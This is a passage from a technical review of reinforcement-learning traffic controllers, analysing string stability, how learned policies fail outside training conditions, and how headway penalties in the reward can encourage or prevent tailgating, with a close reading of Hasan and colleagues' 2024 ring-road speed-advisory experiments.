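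The team then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each car braked more than the one in front, with the drop in speed growing by about 23% per car. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the system's minimum speed, and the system handed control back to the driver. (Korbmacher and colleagues' review gives the last car's drop as 19 mph, but that is the increase over the lead car's drop.) The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph for the last car, so it probably understates the instability of the real cars.

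Longer headways helped less than the braking example might suggest. In simulations of the fitted models, disturbances usually grew more slowly at the longest setting, but the setting made almost no difference for two of the seven models. Korbmacher and colleagues blame slow responses, which manufacturers accept for a comfortable ride. They cite a Swedish test of five cars in which the systems took 1.7 to 2.5 s to react. They also describe a drive of almost 500 km on public roads in which lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable and risked collisions.

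A string-unstable system can still damp some disturbances, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found for lines of moderate length using a 2015 electric car's system in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. Human drivers aren't consistently better or worse than such systems. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analyses test-track runs with lines of five and ten cars and also finds the commercial systems unstable, while 87.5% of its estimates for manual driving were on the stable side. Drivers on Sugiyama's crowded ring, by contrast, amplified disturbances, perhaps because they had so little room.

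### Training on one kind of traffic

A policy that kept a sensible headway on one road can still fail on another. The simplest case is a change in the number of cars. On the 40-car ring, the best constant speed to advise is 8.65 m/s. If five more cars join, the average headway falls from 11 m to 9.2 m and the equilibrium speed to about 7.2 m/s. A policy that has learned to advise 8.65 m/s then makes its car approach the one ahead at almost 1.5 m/s, closing the gap in just over 6 s. From then on, the car follows closely and brakes with every wave. If five cars leave the ring instead, the equilibrium speed rises to about 11.2 m/s, and the same advice keeps every car 2.5 m/s too slow. Stern and colleagues saw the first effect with real cars when they set the target speed slightly too high.

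The obvious remedy is to vary the road during training, as Wu and colleagues did with rings between 220 m and 270 m long. But most training still uses one model of human driving. In *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024) object that researchers often assume that the controlled car knows this model and that the other drivers are too skilled and rational to hit the car in front. Real drivers differ from one another and change over time. Policies that only advise a driver may also depend on the driver obeying perfectly, an assumption that Hasan and colleagues tested for speed-only policies.

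Zhou and colleagues also argue that penalizing unsafe driving in the reward can't guarantee safety, because nobody can predict what a neural network will do in every state. Their controller corrects the learned acceleration at each step to keep headways within safe limits. It still needs an estimate of how the surrounding people drive, which the system learns as it goes.

### Learned controllers in rougher traffic

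*The Lord of the Ring Road* (Chou, Bagabaldo and Bayen, 2022), the widest comparison of ring-road controllers, tested ten controllers in more than 3,000 simulations, with ten runs for each arrangement. It varied only the number and placement of the controlled cars and left the controllers themselves unchanged. It placed the controlled cars either in one block, from a single car up to the whole ring, or evenly among the human drivers, from 2 to 11 cars. For all but one controller, traffic generally improved as the number of controlled cars increased. The learned controller improved traffic more consistently than the other nine.

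In *Navigating Urban Traffic* (Bagabaldo, 2024), most of the controllers, including the learned one, could stabilise traffic on the ring with one controlled car. In the stabilised runs, two others appear with four controlled cars, and an ordinary linear cruise control with nine. But all the human drivers were simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so the comparison doesn't test how a policy copes with people who brake harder.

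In *EnduRL*, Poudel, Li and Heaslip tested how a learned policy copes with changed conditions on a ring of 22 cars. Among ordinary IDM drivers, one car controlled by a policy trained with Wu and colleagues' method calmed the traffic in 74 s, compared with 108 s for FollowerStopper and 119 s for the PI controller. The team then made the human-driven cars accelerate and brake suddenly for six minutes, in patterns modelled on the I-24 recordings. The learned policy then had the lowest throughput of the three, at 1,060 cars an hour against 1,214 and 1,260 for the other two. This was still slightly better than the 986 cars an hour on a ring with no controlled car.

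The results got much worse when copies of the learned policy drove several cars in a row. For each setting, the table shows the worst time to collision among the cars measured. Time to collision is the headway divided by the closing speed, so a lower figure means more danger.

| Share of cars under control | Learned policy: cars/hour | FollowerStopper: cars/hour | Learned policy: time to collision (s) | FollowerStopper: time to collision (s) |
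|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 986 | 986 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5% (one car) | 1,060 | 1,214 | 2.25 | 3.52 |
| 20% | 654 | 1,318 | 1.97 | 3.61 |
| 40% | 338 | 1,346 | 1.92 | 2.86 |
| 60% | 280 | 1,128 | 1.88 | 2.50 |

At 60%, the learned cars cut throughput by more than two thirds compared with no control. Tailgating is an unlikely explanation, because when cars close up they leave more room on the ring and traffic usually speeds up. Their time to collision also changed little as throughput collapsed. Density can't explain the collapse either, since 85 cars per km puts 22 cars on a 259 m ring, which is within the range Wu and colleagues had used. The policy had learned to drive alone among IDM drivers, but here it was following copies of itself in traffic that kept jolting. The collapse is strong evidence that the policy performs poorly outside its training conditions.

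The evidence on safety is more mixed. The single learned car had a time to collision of 2.25 s, well below the 4 s that Poudel and colleagues treat as critical, and FollowerStopper did better at every share. Uncontrolled traffic did worse, at 1.25 s, but the comparison somewhat favors the learned car because 1.25 s is the worst value among 22 cars and 2.25 s comes from one.

The collapse is also hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Chou and colleagues found as they added learned cars. One likely reason for the difference is the harder disturbances. Another is that each team trained its own network, and two networks with similar rewards can behave differently in states that did not occur during either one's training.

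A follow-up suggests that the reward isn't the main cause of this kind of failure. In *CARL*, Poudel, Li and Li (2024) again disturbed a 22-car ring, this time using a model trained on real driving to set the human drivers' accelerations at short range. With one car under Wu and colleagues' policy, whose reward was based on the speed of all the cars, the average speed of the traffic fell 35%, from 4.88 to 3.15 m/s. With one of the team's own policies, whose reward was based on its own speed, less penalties for accelerating and for reacting wrongly to congestion, it fell 11%, from 4.51 to 4.02 m/s.

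So a policy rewarded for its own car's speed can be fairly robust. The new policy also received a forecast of congestion from the cars up to 55 m ahead, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Training used a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.1 s step, which gives much more weight to distant benefits than 0.99 does. The paper reports times to collision only for a second, more cautious policy, so the faster policy's headways are unknown. The cautious car raised the time to collision to 7.95 s, but traffic around it averaged little more than 3 m/s even before the disturbances began.

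### From a ring to a highway

The clearest link between following too closely and failing on a new road comes from *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained policies on single-lane rings, then used them without further training in a simulation of a one-mile stretch of the I-210 highway in Los Angeles, where the policies controlled 5% of the vehicles. The reward penalised each controlled car for departing from the ring's equilibrium speed and for accelerating. The researchers changed the ring length at the start of each trial, choosing between 250 m and 360 m per controlled car, so that the policies wouldn't learn a single speed.

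Policies trained without lane changes worked on small rings but, despite the variety in their training, did badly on the highway. They left too little distance to absorb waves forming ahead, so they passed them on. They had not learned to expect a sudden loss of headway. They had also trained on rings, where a controlled car can influence the traffic in front of it, which it can't do on a highway.

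The team changed both conditions. They trained on longer rings with up to four controlled cars, and they imitated lane changes by making cars appear and disappear at random. Each new car appeared halfway along a gap, suddenly leaving the driver behind with much less room. Policies trained this way removed most of the waves on the simulated highway. Much of the benefit of the longer rings came from adding a second controlled car, and further cars added little.

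The frequency of lane changes in training also mattered. Policies trained with four times as many lane changes as on the real road left large gaps even in light traffic. Vehicles spent less time at a standstill, but their average speed fell.

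## When does a headway penalty cause tailgating, and when does it prevent it?

A headway penalty causes tailgating if it grows with the controlled vehicle's distance from its leader, and discourages tailgating if it applies only when the vehicle gets too close. The effect also depends on whose headways the reward counts. On a single-lane ring, a penalty on long headways, summed over every car, has the same total whatever the cars do, so it can neither cause nor prevent tailgating. Its only possible effect there is to make a crash score better than driving on.

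### Opposite formulas under one name

The simplest large-headway penalty turns the speed-only reward into

reward = v − w × h

where *v* is the car's speed, *h* is its headway, and the weight *w* sets how much speed a metre of headway is worth. A small-headway penalty gives

reward = v − w × max(h_min − h, 0)

The last part is the shortfall below a minimum headway h_min, or zero if there is no shortfall. Suppose that *w* is 1, h_min is 9 m, and a car travelling at 9 m/s reduces its headway from 11 m to 3 m. The reward rises from −2 to 6 with the large-headway penalty, but falls from 9 to 3 with the small-headway penalty.

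A reward can reasonably penalise long headways, because closer following leaves room for other cars and a long gap on a multi-lane road encourages drivers to cut in. On a ring road, the learned controllers of Wu and colleagues left longer gaps than FollowerStopper and the PI controller, and the team suggests using this observation to design better rewards for multi-lane traffic.

The same team also trained policies for several consecutive cars on a 230 m ring, with a reward based on the speed of all 22 vehicles. The controlled cars learned to follow more closely than the simulated human drivers, which let all the vehicles go faster. With 11 controlled cars, the average speed reached 4.44 m/s, compared with 3.45 m/s for evenly spaced IDM drivers. An IDM driver at 4.44 m/s keeps a headway of 6.4 m, which leaves about 4.5 m for each controlled car, or a time headway of 1 s, which is close but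 not reckless.

### A penalty on the controlled vehicle's own headway

Under a speed-only reward, the controlled vehicle gains reward only once from closing up on the car ahead. If it is penalized for large headways, it benefits at every step it stays close.

With a penalty weight of 1 on the 40-car ring, a car that closes from 11 m to 3 m gains 8 m on its leader, worth 80 points at ten points per metre. It also reduces its penalty by 8 points per step, or about 24,000 points over an episode of 3,000 steps. By the earlier estimates, removing the wave gains the car 480 m and loses it 20 m, a net 4,600 points. Closing up is therefore worth about five times as much as smoothing the traffic, and the two are equal only when the weight falls to about 0.19. Raising the discount factor could correct short-sighted behaviour under a speed-only reward, but it doesn't help here because closing up reduces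 the penalty at every later step.

The penalty also discourages smoothing. A car needs spare headway to absorb a wave, but it loses 20 points per step if it opens an extra 20 m. That is more than twice the reward it gets for driving at the equilibrium speed of 8.96 m/s.

Penalizing headway only above a threshold removes most of the incentive to tailgate. Zhou and colleagues subtract one point only when the controlled vehicle's time headway is 2.5 s or more. In their simulation, the equilibrium spacing is 20 m at 15 m/s, a headway of 1.33 s. At that speed the penalty starts at 37.5 m, so the car can drop back another 17 m without penalty, and closing up from 20 m to 5 m doesn't reduce its penalty.

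However, their reward doesn't rule out a headway of 5 m. Their safety term subtracts points when the time to collision falls below 4 s, but a car that matches its leader's speed isn't closing in, so this term doesn't penalize it at any headway. The only limit is their separate safety constraint on the learned acceleration, which keeps a time headway of at least 0.3 s. At 15 m/s this is 4.5 m, far too little for a person who takes a second to react.

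### Every headway on the ring

Hasan and colleagues designed their 2024 reward to cure the tailgating they attributed to the speed-only version. Apart from a term for changes in the advice, it is

reward = average of (vᵢ − hᵢ) over all 40 vehicles

with both weights set to 1. They argue that penalising everyone's headway "ensures that there is no tailgating behavior", because the controlled vehicle can't then be the only car going fast at a short headway. They want all the cars to drive as fast as possible with the same minimum headway.

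On a ring, the headways can't all shrink because they always add up to the length of the road minus the lengths of the cars, which is 440 m for the 40 cars here.

When a car moves forward by a metre, its own headway shrinks by a metre and the headway behind it grows by a metre. The average is 11 m in free-flowing traffic, in a jam, and behind a tailgater. (Wu and colleagues rely on the same constraint to calculate the equilibrium speed for a mixture of different drivers.)

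The headway term therefore subtracts 11 points from every step, whatever the policy does. Every policy that completes the 3,000 steps loses the same 33,000 points, so the policy that scored best without the penalty still scores best with it. Discounting shrinks the loss equally for all of them. Only the average speed of all the vehicles affects how these policies rank. Hasan and colleagues' new policies did outperform the speed-only ones, but on full-length episodes the headway term can't be the reason.

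The penalty fails because it is linear. Squaring each headway before averaging would produce the even spacing that Hasan and colleagues wanted, because one very long headway would then add more to the penalty than several moderate ones. The table compares the two forms for three ways of dividing the 440 m.

| Arrangement of the 40 cars | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All at 11 m | −11 | −121 |
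| Controlled vehicle at 3 m, the others at 11.2 m | −11 | −122.6 |
| Jam: 20 cars at 2 m, 20 cars at 20 m | −11 | −202 |

With the squared penalty, the lone tailgater loses 1.6 points per step. The extra room it leaves the other drivers would raise the average speed by only 0.2 m/s, so at a weight of 1, tailgating no longer increases the total reward. The jam loses 81 points relative to even spacing, so a designer would probably choose a far smaller weight.

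The sum is also constant only when headway is measured as a distance. Time headway is 1.23 s at the equilibrium speed, but 3 s for a car moving at 1 m/s with 3 m in front of it, and infinite for a stationary car. A penalty on every car's time headway would fall mostly on slow traffic.

### The two nearest headways

A real car can't measure the headway of every vehicle on the road. Hasan and colleagues suggest that penalising only two headways, the controlled vehicle's own and that of the car behind it, could produce equivalent behaviour, but they did not use this reward.

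If the controlled vehicle moves forward by a metre, the headway in front of it shrinks and the one behind it grows, so the total stays the same until the driver behind reacts. That driver now has a longer headway than they want, and closes up. At 9 m/s, an IDM driver with the usual parameter values closes about nine tenths of the extra metre within 10 s.

Once traffic has settled, the car behind keeps roughly its usual headway however closely the controlled vehicle follows the car in front. If the controlled vehicle closes from 11 m to 3 m, its headway and that of the car behind add up to 14.2 m instead of 22 m. The other 7.8 m is added to the headways of the other 38 cars on the ring, which this reward doesn't include.

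So the two-headway version rewards tailgating after a delay of a few seconds. Even with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, moving up by a metre brings about two thirds of the reward it would bring under a penalty on the controlled vehicle's headway alone. A penalty on all the cars' headways neither encourages nor discourages tailgating on a ring, so the two versions that Hasan and colleagues call equivalent differ in their effect on the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

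### Packing the column on an open road

On an open single-lane road, the headways in a column of cars add up to the distance from the first car to the last, minus the lengths of the cars in between. If the controlled vehicle closes up by 8 m, the drivers behind it follow, and the whole column becomes 8 m shorter. If the penalty averages headway over 40 cars and has a weight of 1, this raises the reward by 0.2 points per step. The speed term doesn't offset this small gain, because closing up doesn't slow anyone down in steady traffic.

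Equal weights cause a larger problem on an open road. An IDM driver with the usual values wants 2 m plus at least one more metre for every m/s of speed, so the gain in speed and the growth in headway cancel out. For a column moving steadily, with every driver at the preferred headway, the reward comes to:

| Speed (m/s) | Headway (m) | Speed minus headway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 12.1 | −2.1 |
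| 20 | 24.6 | −4.6 |
| 25 | 37.5 | −12.5 |

No moving column scores higher than a stationary queue. A single controlled vehicle couldn't exploit this by stopping, because its leader would drive off and its headway would grow without limit. But the reward no longer serves its main purpose, which was to favour faster traffic. A weight of 0.1 would restore the right order, with the stationary queue scoring −0.2 and the column at 20 m/s scoring 17.5.

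### When a crash scores better than driving on

Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step doesn't change how episodes of equal length compare, but it matters if the policy can change how long an episode lasts.

In the 2024 experiments, traffic under the new policies moved at just below 8 m/s with an average headway of about 11 m, so each step scored about −3. Even perfectly smooth traffic would have scored −2. At −3 per step, a full episode of 3,000 steps totals about −9,000. If a collision ends the episode and carries no penalty of its own, a crash after 10 s leaves the total at −300. Crashing still scores better with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at −190 compared with −300 for driving on. Without the headway term, each step would score about +8, and a crash would reduce the total by ending the episode early.

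It is uncertain whether this affected the training. In *PeRP*, the same group's 2023 paper, a collision ended the episode with no reward, but the 2024 paper doesn't state its collision rule. It does report that policies trained from scratch on the new reward collided early in training, which Hasan and colleagues attribute to instability. A reward that favours crashing would also cause early collisions, but so would the ordinary mistakes of an untrained policy.

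They avoided these collisions by training a residual policy, which adds a learned correction to the advice of an existing policy, in this case up to 10 m/s either way. The existing policy already drove safely, so starting from it would also have made the new policy less likely to learn to crash for a higher reward. The finished policies kept traffic moving at close to 8 m/s, so they evidently hadn't learned to crash.

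The exact totals are somewhat uncertain because of the reward term for changes in the advice. Hasan and colleagues intend it to discourage sudden jumps, but their formula adds half the size of each jump to the reward instead of subtracting it. As printed, the formula would add 10 points for a jump of 20 m/s, more than the traffic could gain through speed. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the residual policies made smaller jumps than the speed-only ones. With a minus sign, the reward per step is even further below zero.

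A designer can fix the problem by making the collision penalty larger than the total penalty for the rest of the episode, which here means over 300 points with discounting. Alternatively, the designer can add a constant to the reward so that ordinary driving scores above zero.

### The small-headway penalty in Flow

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward that uses such a constant. They propose a standard document for recording what a learning system optimises, and illustrate it with an imaginary deployment of a Flow policy at a freeway exit in California. The reward is

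reward = v_des − |v_des − v| − α × Σ max(h_min − hᵢ, 0)

Here *v* is the speed of the traffic as a whole and v_des is the desired speed, 25 m/s. The sum is over the controlled vehicles, and hᵢ is the time headway of vehicle i in seconds. The threshold h_min (confusingly written h_max in the original) is 1 s, and the weight α is 0.1.

When traffic is slower than 25 m/s, the first two parts of the reward simplify to *v*. For example, traffic at 8 m/s scores 25 − 17 = 8. Without the constant 25, it would score −17, and ending the run early would increase the total reward. Gilbert and colleagues say the constant is meant to discourage collisions, which cut simulation runs short.

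The last term of the reward penalises following too closely, which the paper describes as a known trigger of stop-and-go waves. The penalty is zero at the 40-car ring's equilibrium, where the time headway is 1.23 s. A car with a time headway of 0.5 s is 0.5 s below the 1 s threshold and loses 0.05 points, as much as it would lose if traffic slowed by 0.05 m/s. Even a car touching its leader's bumper loses only 0.1 points.

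The penalty is too small to discourage tailgating on the 40-car ring. When the controlled vehicle shortens its gap from 11 m to 3 m, the extra room for the other cars raises the speed of smooth traffic by 0.2 m/s. The vehicle's time headway falls to 0.33 s, which incurs a penalty of 0.067, so the reward still rises by 0.13. The penalty's weight would have to be about 0.3 to cancel the gain. On a longer ring with the same density, the extra room is shared among more drivers, so the speed gain is smaller, and the 0.067 penalty outweighs it above about 120 cars.

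The effect of a headway penalty depends on its size relative to the speed term. One reward in Flow's library gives controlled cars 0.1 points per m/s of their own speed by default. With that speed term, a penalty of 0.05 would offset a gain of 0.5 m/s, ten times as much as in the reward above.

The threat of a crash deters tailgating much more strongly than the headway penalty does. With the discount factor of 0.999 in Gilbert and colleagues' example, continuing to drive at 8 m/s is worth up to 8,000 points, while following at a headway of 0.5 s for the same time incurs a penalty of 50. A collision risk of one in 160 would therefore matter as much as the headway penalty.

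Some designers rely on the collision penalty alone to deter tailgating. The documentation of highway-env, a set of simulated driving tasks, describes a typical reward with terms for speed and collisions but none for headway. The stated reason is that the agent should learn to keep a safe distance because the car in front "could brake at any time". This works only if that car does brake hard in training, which simulated drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) rarely do. The main advantage of a small-headway penalty is that it applies whether or not a crash follows, but its weight must be large enough to affect the agent's behavior.

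### Rewards that peak at a target headway

A third design penalises headways on both sides of a target. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, use one for a policy that learned to follow recorded cars from the I-80 highway near San Francisco. The target grows with the car's speed:

target headway = S₀ + vT

S₀ is the gap at standstill and T is the chosen time gap in seconds. A car that keeps to this target has room for a reaction delay of at least T, provided that it can brake as hard as its leader. The reward for headway is a ratio of two values of a lognormal curve, a lopsided bell curve. With the paper's settings, it simplifies to

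reward = exp(−½ × [ln(headway / target)]²)

This equals 1 at the target and falls towards zero on both sides. The next table compares it with the other designs for a car at 9 m/s. With S₀ = 2 m and T = 1 s, the target is 11 m.

| Headway | Linear large-headway penalty, weight 1 | Zhou and colleagues' threshold penalty | Flow's small-headway penalty | Kumar and colleagues' target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
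| 3 m | −3 | 0 | −0.067 | 0.43 |
| 5.5 m | −5.5 | 0 | −0.039 | 0.79 |
| 11 m | −11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 22 m | −22 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 40 m | −40 | −1 | 0 | 0.43 |

Only the linear penalty scores best at the shortest headway. The target reward has a broad peak, so a car can open its gap to 22 m, double the target, to absorb a wave and lose just 0.21 points per step. But it loses the same amount at 5.5 m, half the target, where it has only 0.6 s to react and risks a collision rather than wasting road space. Narrowing the curve by reducing its width parameter from 1 to 0.5 would make the reward stricter, lowering the score at 5.5 m from 0.79 to 0.38.

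Kumar and colleagues address part of this risk with other terms. They subtract points when the time to collision is short, and they subtract 50 points (before weighting) for a crash. As in Zhou and colleagues' reward, the time-to-collision term has no effect on a car that follows too closely at the same speed as its leader.

The target reward doesn't favour fast traffic either. A car moving at 1 m/s with a 3 m gap ahead is exactly on target, so it gets the full score. The reward also depends on only one car, so helping the drivers behind doesn't directly increase it.

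The target does provide explicit control over how closely the car follows. The policy receives T as an input, so the same trained network can drive with a short gap or a long one. Kumar and colleagues simulated lines of these cars with different mixtures of T. When 60% of the cars used 1 s and the rest were split between 1.5 s and 2 s, the road could carry 1,773 vehicles an hour. When 60% used 2 s and the rest were split between the shorter gaps, capacity was 15% lower, at 1,508.

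## What happened when the headway of every vehicle was added to the reward?

Policies trained with the new reward scored 1% to 23% higher than speed-only policies in simulation, and 4% to 41% higher with people driving. But the experiment gives little evidence that the headway term caused these gains. The two kinds of policy differed in several other ways, and nearly all of the gain in simulation came with drivers who went slower than the policy advised and so held up traffic instead of tailgating.

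Hasan and colleagues published the experiment in the *ACM Journal on Autonomous Transportation Systems* in October 2024. It used the 40-car ring.

### The new reward and the residual policies

The reward combines the average speed and average headway of all 40 cars, each with a weight of 1, and a third term, with a weight of 0.5, for how much each piece of advice differs from the one before. Hasan and colleagues meant the third term to discourage jumps, so its printed plus sign is probably a misprint. With a minus sign, the term would strongly discourage them. A policy that alternated between 15 and 50 mph would lose 7.8 points per step, about as much as it earns from an average speed of 8 m/s. The project page still lists the code as "Coming Soon", so readers can't check there which sign the team used.

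Hasan and colleagues used this reward to train residual policies. They first trained a speed-only policy and left it unchanged. A second network then received the same inputs plus the first policy's advice, and chose a correction between −10 and +10 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. If the first policy advised 8 m/s and the second chose +3, the driver saw 11 m/s for the next 5, 7 or 10 s. Starting from a working policy saves training time, but the result can keep its faults, and they report that some of the speed-only policies' large jumps remained in the corrected advice.

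They also tried a personalised version, in which another network inferred the driver's habits from recent driving. A third version, meant to show the best possible performance, received the simulated driver's true habits. It scored slightly below the plain residual policy with 5-second holds and well below it with 7-second holds, so knowing the driver's habits evidently wasn't the main source of improvement.

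The residual policies were trained with deliberately imperfect simulated drivers, whereas the speed-only formulation assumes that drivers follow the advice exactly. Each simulated driver reacted 2 to 6 s late and fluctuated around an intended speed. That intended speed differed from the advised speed by a fixed amount for each driver, in multiples of 2.5 m/s up to 7.5 m/s above or below.

### A score made mostly of speed

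The main measure is the congestion factor:

congestion factor = average speed − log₁₀(standard deviation of speed)

Both quantities are in m/s and describe only the controlled vehicle. If it averages 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, it scores 8 − 0.30 = 7.70. Halving the standard deviation to 1 m/s raises the score to 8.00, the same gain as driving 0.3 m/s faster.

Steadiness therefore has little effect on the score. A car averaging 8 m/s in a strong wave, with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, scores 7.52, while a car with a much smoother ride, averaging 7 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, scores 7.30.

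On a single-lane ring, the controlled vehicle's average speed is a reasonable estimate of the average for all vehicles, because no car can get far ahead of the others. The standard deviation of its speed is harder to interpret. A car that spends a third of a trial at 5 m/s and the rest at 9 m/s has a standard deviation of 1.9 m/s, while one that stays at 5 m/s throughout has a standard deviation of zero. A car can therefore score worse on this measure because it recovered from a jam.

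### The gain came with slow drivers

For each type of policy and hold time, Hasan and colleagues ran the best of their five trained policies 100 times. The table gives averages for the speed-only policies, the plain residual policies and constant advice of 8.65 m/s. The ± figures show how much scores varied between runs.

| Hold time | Policy | Congestion factor | Average speed (m/s) | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
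|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Constant speed | 6.50 ± 1.98 | 6.54 | 1.59 |
| 5 s | Speed-only | 6.83 ± 2.28 | 7.29 | 3.06 |
| 5 s | Residual | 7.42 ± 0.34 | 7.86 | 3.26 |
| 7 s | Speed-only | 6.56 ± 1.72 | 6.98 | 2.25 |
| 7 s | Residual | 7.31 ± 0.59 | 7.71 | 2.80 |
| 10 s | Speed-only | 6.00 ± 2.26 | 6.39 | 2.36 |
| 10 s | Residual | 7.27 ± 0.73 | 7.62 | 2.75 |

The residual policies scored higher because their cars went faster, though the cars' speeds were less steady at all three hold times. The policies were much more consistent from one run to the next, and the breakdown by type of driver shows why. The next table gives congestion factors for the shortest and longest holds.

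| Driver's habit, relative to the advice | Speed-only, 5 s | Residual, 5 s | Speed-only, 10 s | Residual, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s slower | 3.34 | 6.75 | 1.04 | 5.57 |
| 5 m/s slower | 4.47 | 7.60 | 3.37 | 7.75 |
| 2.5 m/s slower | 6.80 | 7.59 | 5.70 | 7.54 |
| As advised | 7.45 | 7.51 | 7.50 | 7.47 |
| 2.5 m/s faster | 7.61 | 7.45 | 7.72 | 7.45 |
| 5 m/s faster | 7.50 | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.60 |
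| 7.5 m/s faster | 7.40 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.51 |

The two kinds of policy did about equally well with drivers who matched or exceeded the advice. The 7-second results are similar, except that the residual policy scored about 0.5 higher with drivers who followed the advice.

The 10-second speed-only policy appears to have advised speeds close to the best constant speed for this ring, 8.65 m/s. Drivers who went 7.5, 5 and 2.5 m/s below its advice averaged 1.3, 3.7 and 5.8 m/s, and adding back the differences gives average advice of 8.3 to 8.8 m/s. The policy failed because some drivers went much slower than it advised, and on a single-lane ring one car at 1.3 m/s holds all the others to about the same speed.

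Constant advice fails for the same reason. If the advised speed is 8.65 m/s, a driver who subtracts 7.5 m/s from it drives at just over 1 m/s. The residual policies compensated by advising slow drivers to go faster.

It is less clear that the residual policies smoothed traffic better than no advice, because the results include no run without advice. The nearest substitute is the driver who tried to drive 7.5 m/s faster than the 10-second speed-only policy advised. That meant aiming for about 16 m/s, twice the speed of the traffic, so the driver could do little but follow the car ahead. This driver scored 7.49, while the residual policy averaged 7.27 across all drivers. For the 5-second policies, the figures were 7.40 and 7.42.

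Traffic did become somewhat smoother. When drivers went 5 m/s slower than the 10-second residual policy advised, the car averaged 7.9 m/s with a standard deviation of only 1.46 m/s. Hasan and colleagues also show sample runs in which all the cars' speeds converge towards the end. But a driver who constantly chases the car ahead is the most likely to tailgate, and that driver scores about as well on the congestion factor as the new policies do.

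### Sixteen people in a driving simulator

The same policies then advised 16 people in a driving simulator, without further training. *Lessons in Cooperation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in more detail. The participants were mostly in their twenties and had driven for 5.5 years on average. Each tried nine policies in random order: the speed-only, plain residual and personalised residual policies at each of the three hold times. They drove for 90 s without advice, so that waves could form, and then for 200 s with it.

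The speedometer showed the advised speed as a red line inside a green band that extended 1 m/s to either side. Participants tried to stay in the band but were told to ignore any advice that seemed unsafe.

After each trial, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, where lower is better, and the system's usability on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Hold time | Policy | Congestion factor | Average speed (m/s) | Workload | Usability |
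|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Speed-only | 5.99 ± 0.86 | 6.33 | 10.1 | 48.0 |
| 5 s | Residual | 7.03 ± 0.68 | 7.31 | 10.7 | 48.0 |
| 7 s | Speed-only | 5.34 ± 0.61 | 5.55 | 7.7 | 61.6 |
| 7 s | Residual | 6.56 ± 0.76 | 6.88 | 9.1 | 60.2 |
| 10 s | Speed-only | 4.82 ± 0.63 | 5.01 | 6.0 | 65.5 |
| 10 s | Residual | 6.62 ± 0.64 | 6.75 | 6.4 | 72.5 |

The congestion factor differed significantly between types of policy (p < 0.001). The personalised policy beat the speed-only one by 41% with 10-second holds but by only 4% with 5-second holds. The paper's headline figure of 40% comes from the 10-second result.

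The speed-only policies had the lowest workload score at every hold time, although participants called them frustrating in interviews. Neither workload nor usability differed significantly between types of policy. Hold time mattered much more, and participants preferred 10 s because it gave them time to act on the advice. Even then, they rated their likelihood of using the system on a highway at only 2.8 out of 5.

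### Did anyone tailgate?

The results don't show this directly, because none of the tables reports headways or collisions. The companion paper gives an average of 0.875 restarts per participant after collisions, or 14 restarts over 144 trials. It doesn't say which policies the participants were using, and the team repeated those trials, so the crashes don't affect any policy's score.

The indirect evidence suggests that the problem was mostly long gaps. Hasan and colleagues plotted the cars' positions over time and found more white space between the lines under the speed-only policies, which they attribute to the advised driver holding up traffic. They also note that the residual policies generally advised higher speeds, and one participant said of a personalised policy that "it was guiding me to go a little bit faster". If tailgating had been the main problem, a successful correction would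 have had to slow the driver down.

Participants disliked jumps in the advised speed, which sometimes exceeded 20 m/s under the speed-only policies but stayed below about 10 m/s under the residual policies. One participant described "slamming down on the accelerator a lot of times" to keep up with a speed-only policy.

A few comments suggest close following. Some participants said that a policy giving constant advice failed to slow them down as they approached the car ahead, which they considered dangerous. Another felt that the system had "no understanding of the distance" to the car ahead. All 16 participants said they were uncomfortable with advice that was too fast, and they ignored it. Their caution would have hidden any tailgating that the advice encouraged. The companion paper doesn't link these comments to particular rewards.

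The complaints about slow advice also need careful interpretation. One participant felt out of place when the policy advised 20 mph with no cars in front. That is 8.9 m/s, almost exactly the ring's equilibrium speed, and a car needs an empty stretch ahead to absorb a wave. Many participants preferred 25 to 35 mph, which traffic on this ring could not sustain. Some also preferred to tailgate, following at one car's length. At 25 mph, a gap of that size, about 5 m, is a time headway of 0.45 s.

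### What else could explain the improvement?

The headways on a ring always add up to the same length, so the headway term subtracted the same amount from the reward of every policy that completed an episode and can't explain why one outperformed another. Replacing the controlled vehicle's own speed with the average speed of all vehicles should also make little difference on a single-lane ring. The penalty for changing the advice, if it was a penalty, is therefore the part of the new reward most likely to have had an effect, and it could account for the smaller jumps.

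The most likely cause of the higher scores is training with imperfect drivers. The gain appeared almost entirely with drivers who undershot the advice, and the residual policies had been trained with such drivers. A later study involving some of the same researchers, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Advisories Under Driving Compliance Errors* (2025), supports this explanation. It reports that policies trained with varied reaction delays and speed errors achieved up to 2.2 times the average speed of policies trained without them.

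The residual design brought other advantages. Each residual policy had 1,000 training iterations on top of its speed-only base's 1,000. The team also selected twice, picking the best of five base policies and then the best of five corrections. If training results follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a second round of selection can raise the score even if the new reward is no better. Finally, the corrections came in steps of 1 m/s. The 2023 version of the speed-only policy chose from speeds 2.1 m/s apart, and if the 2024 version did the same, the smaller steps let the residual policies get closer to the best speed.

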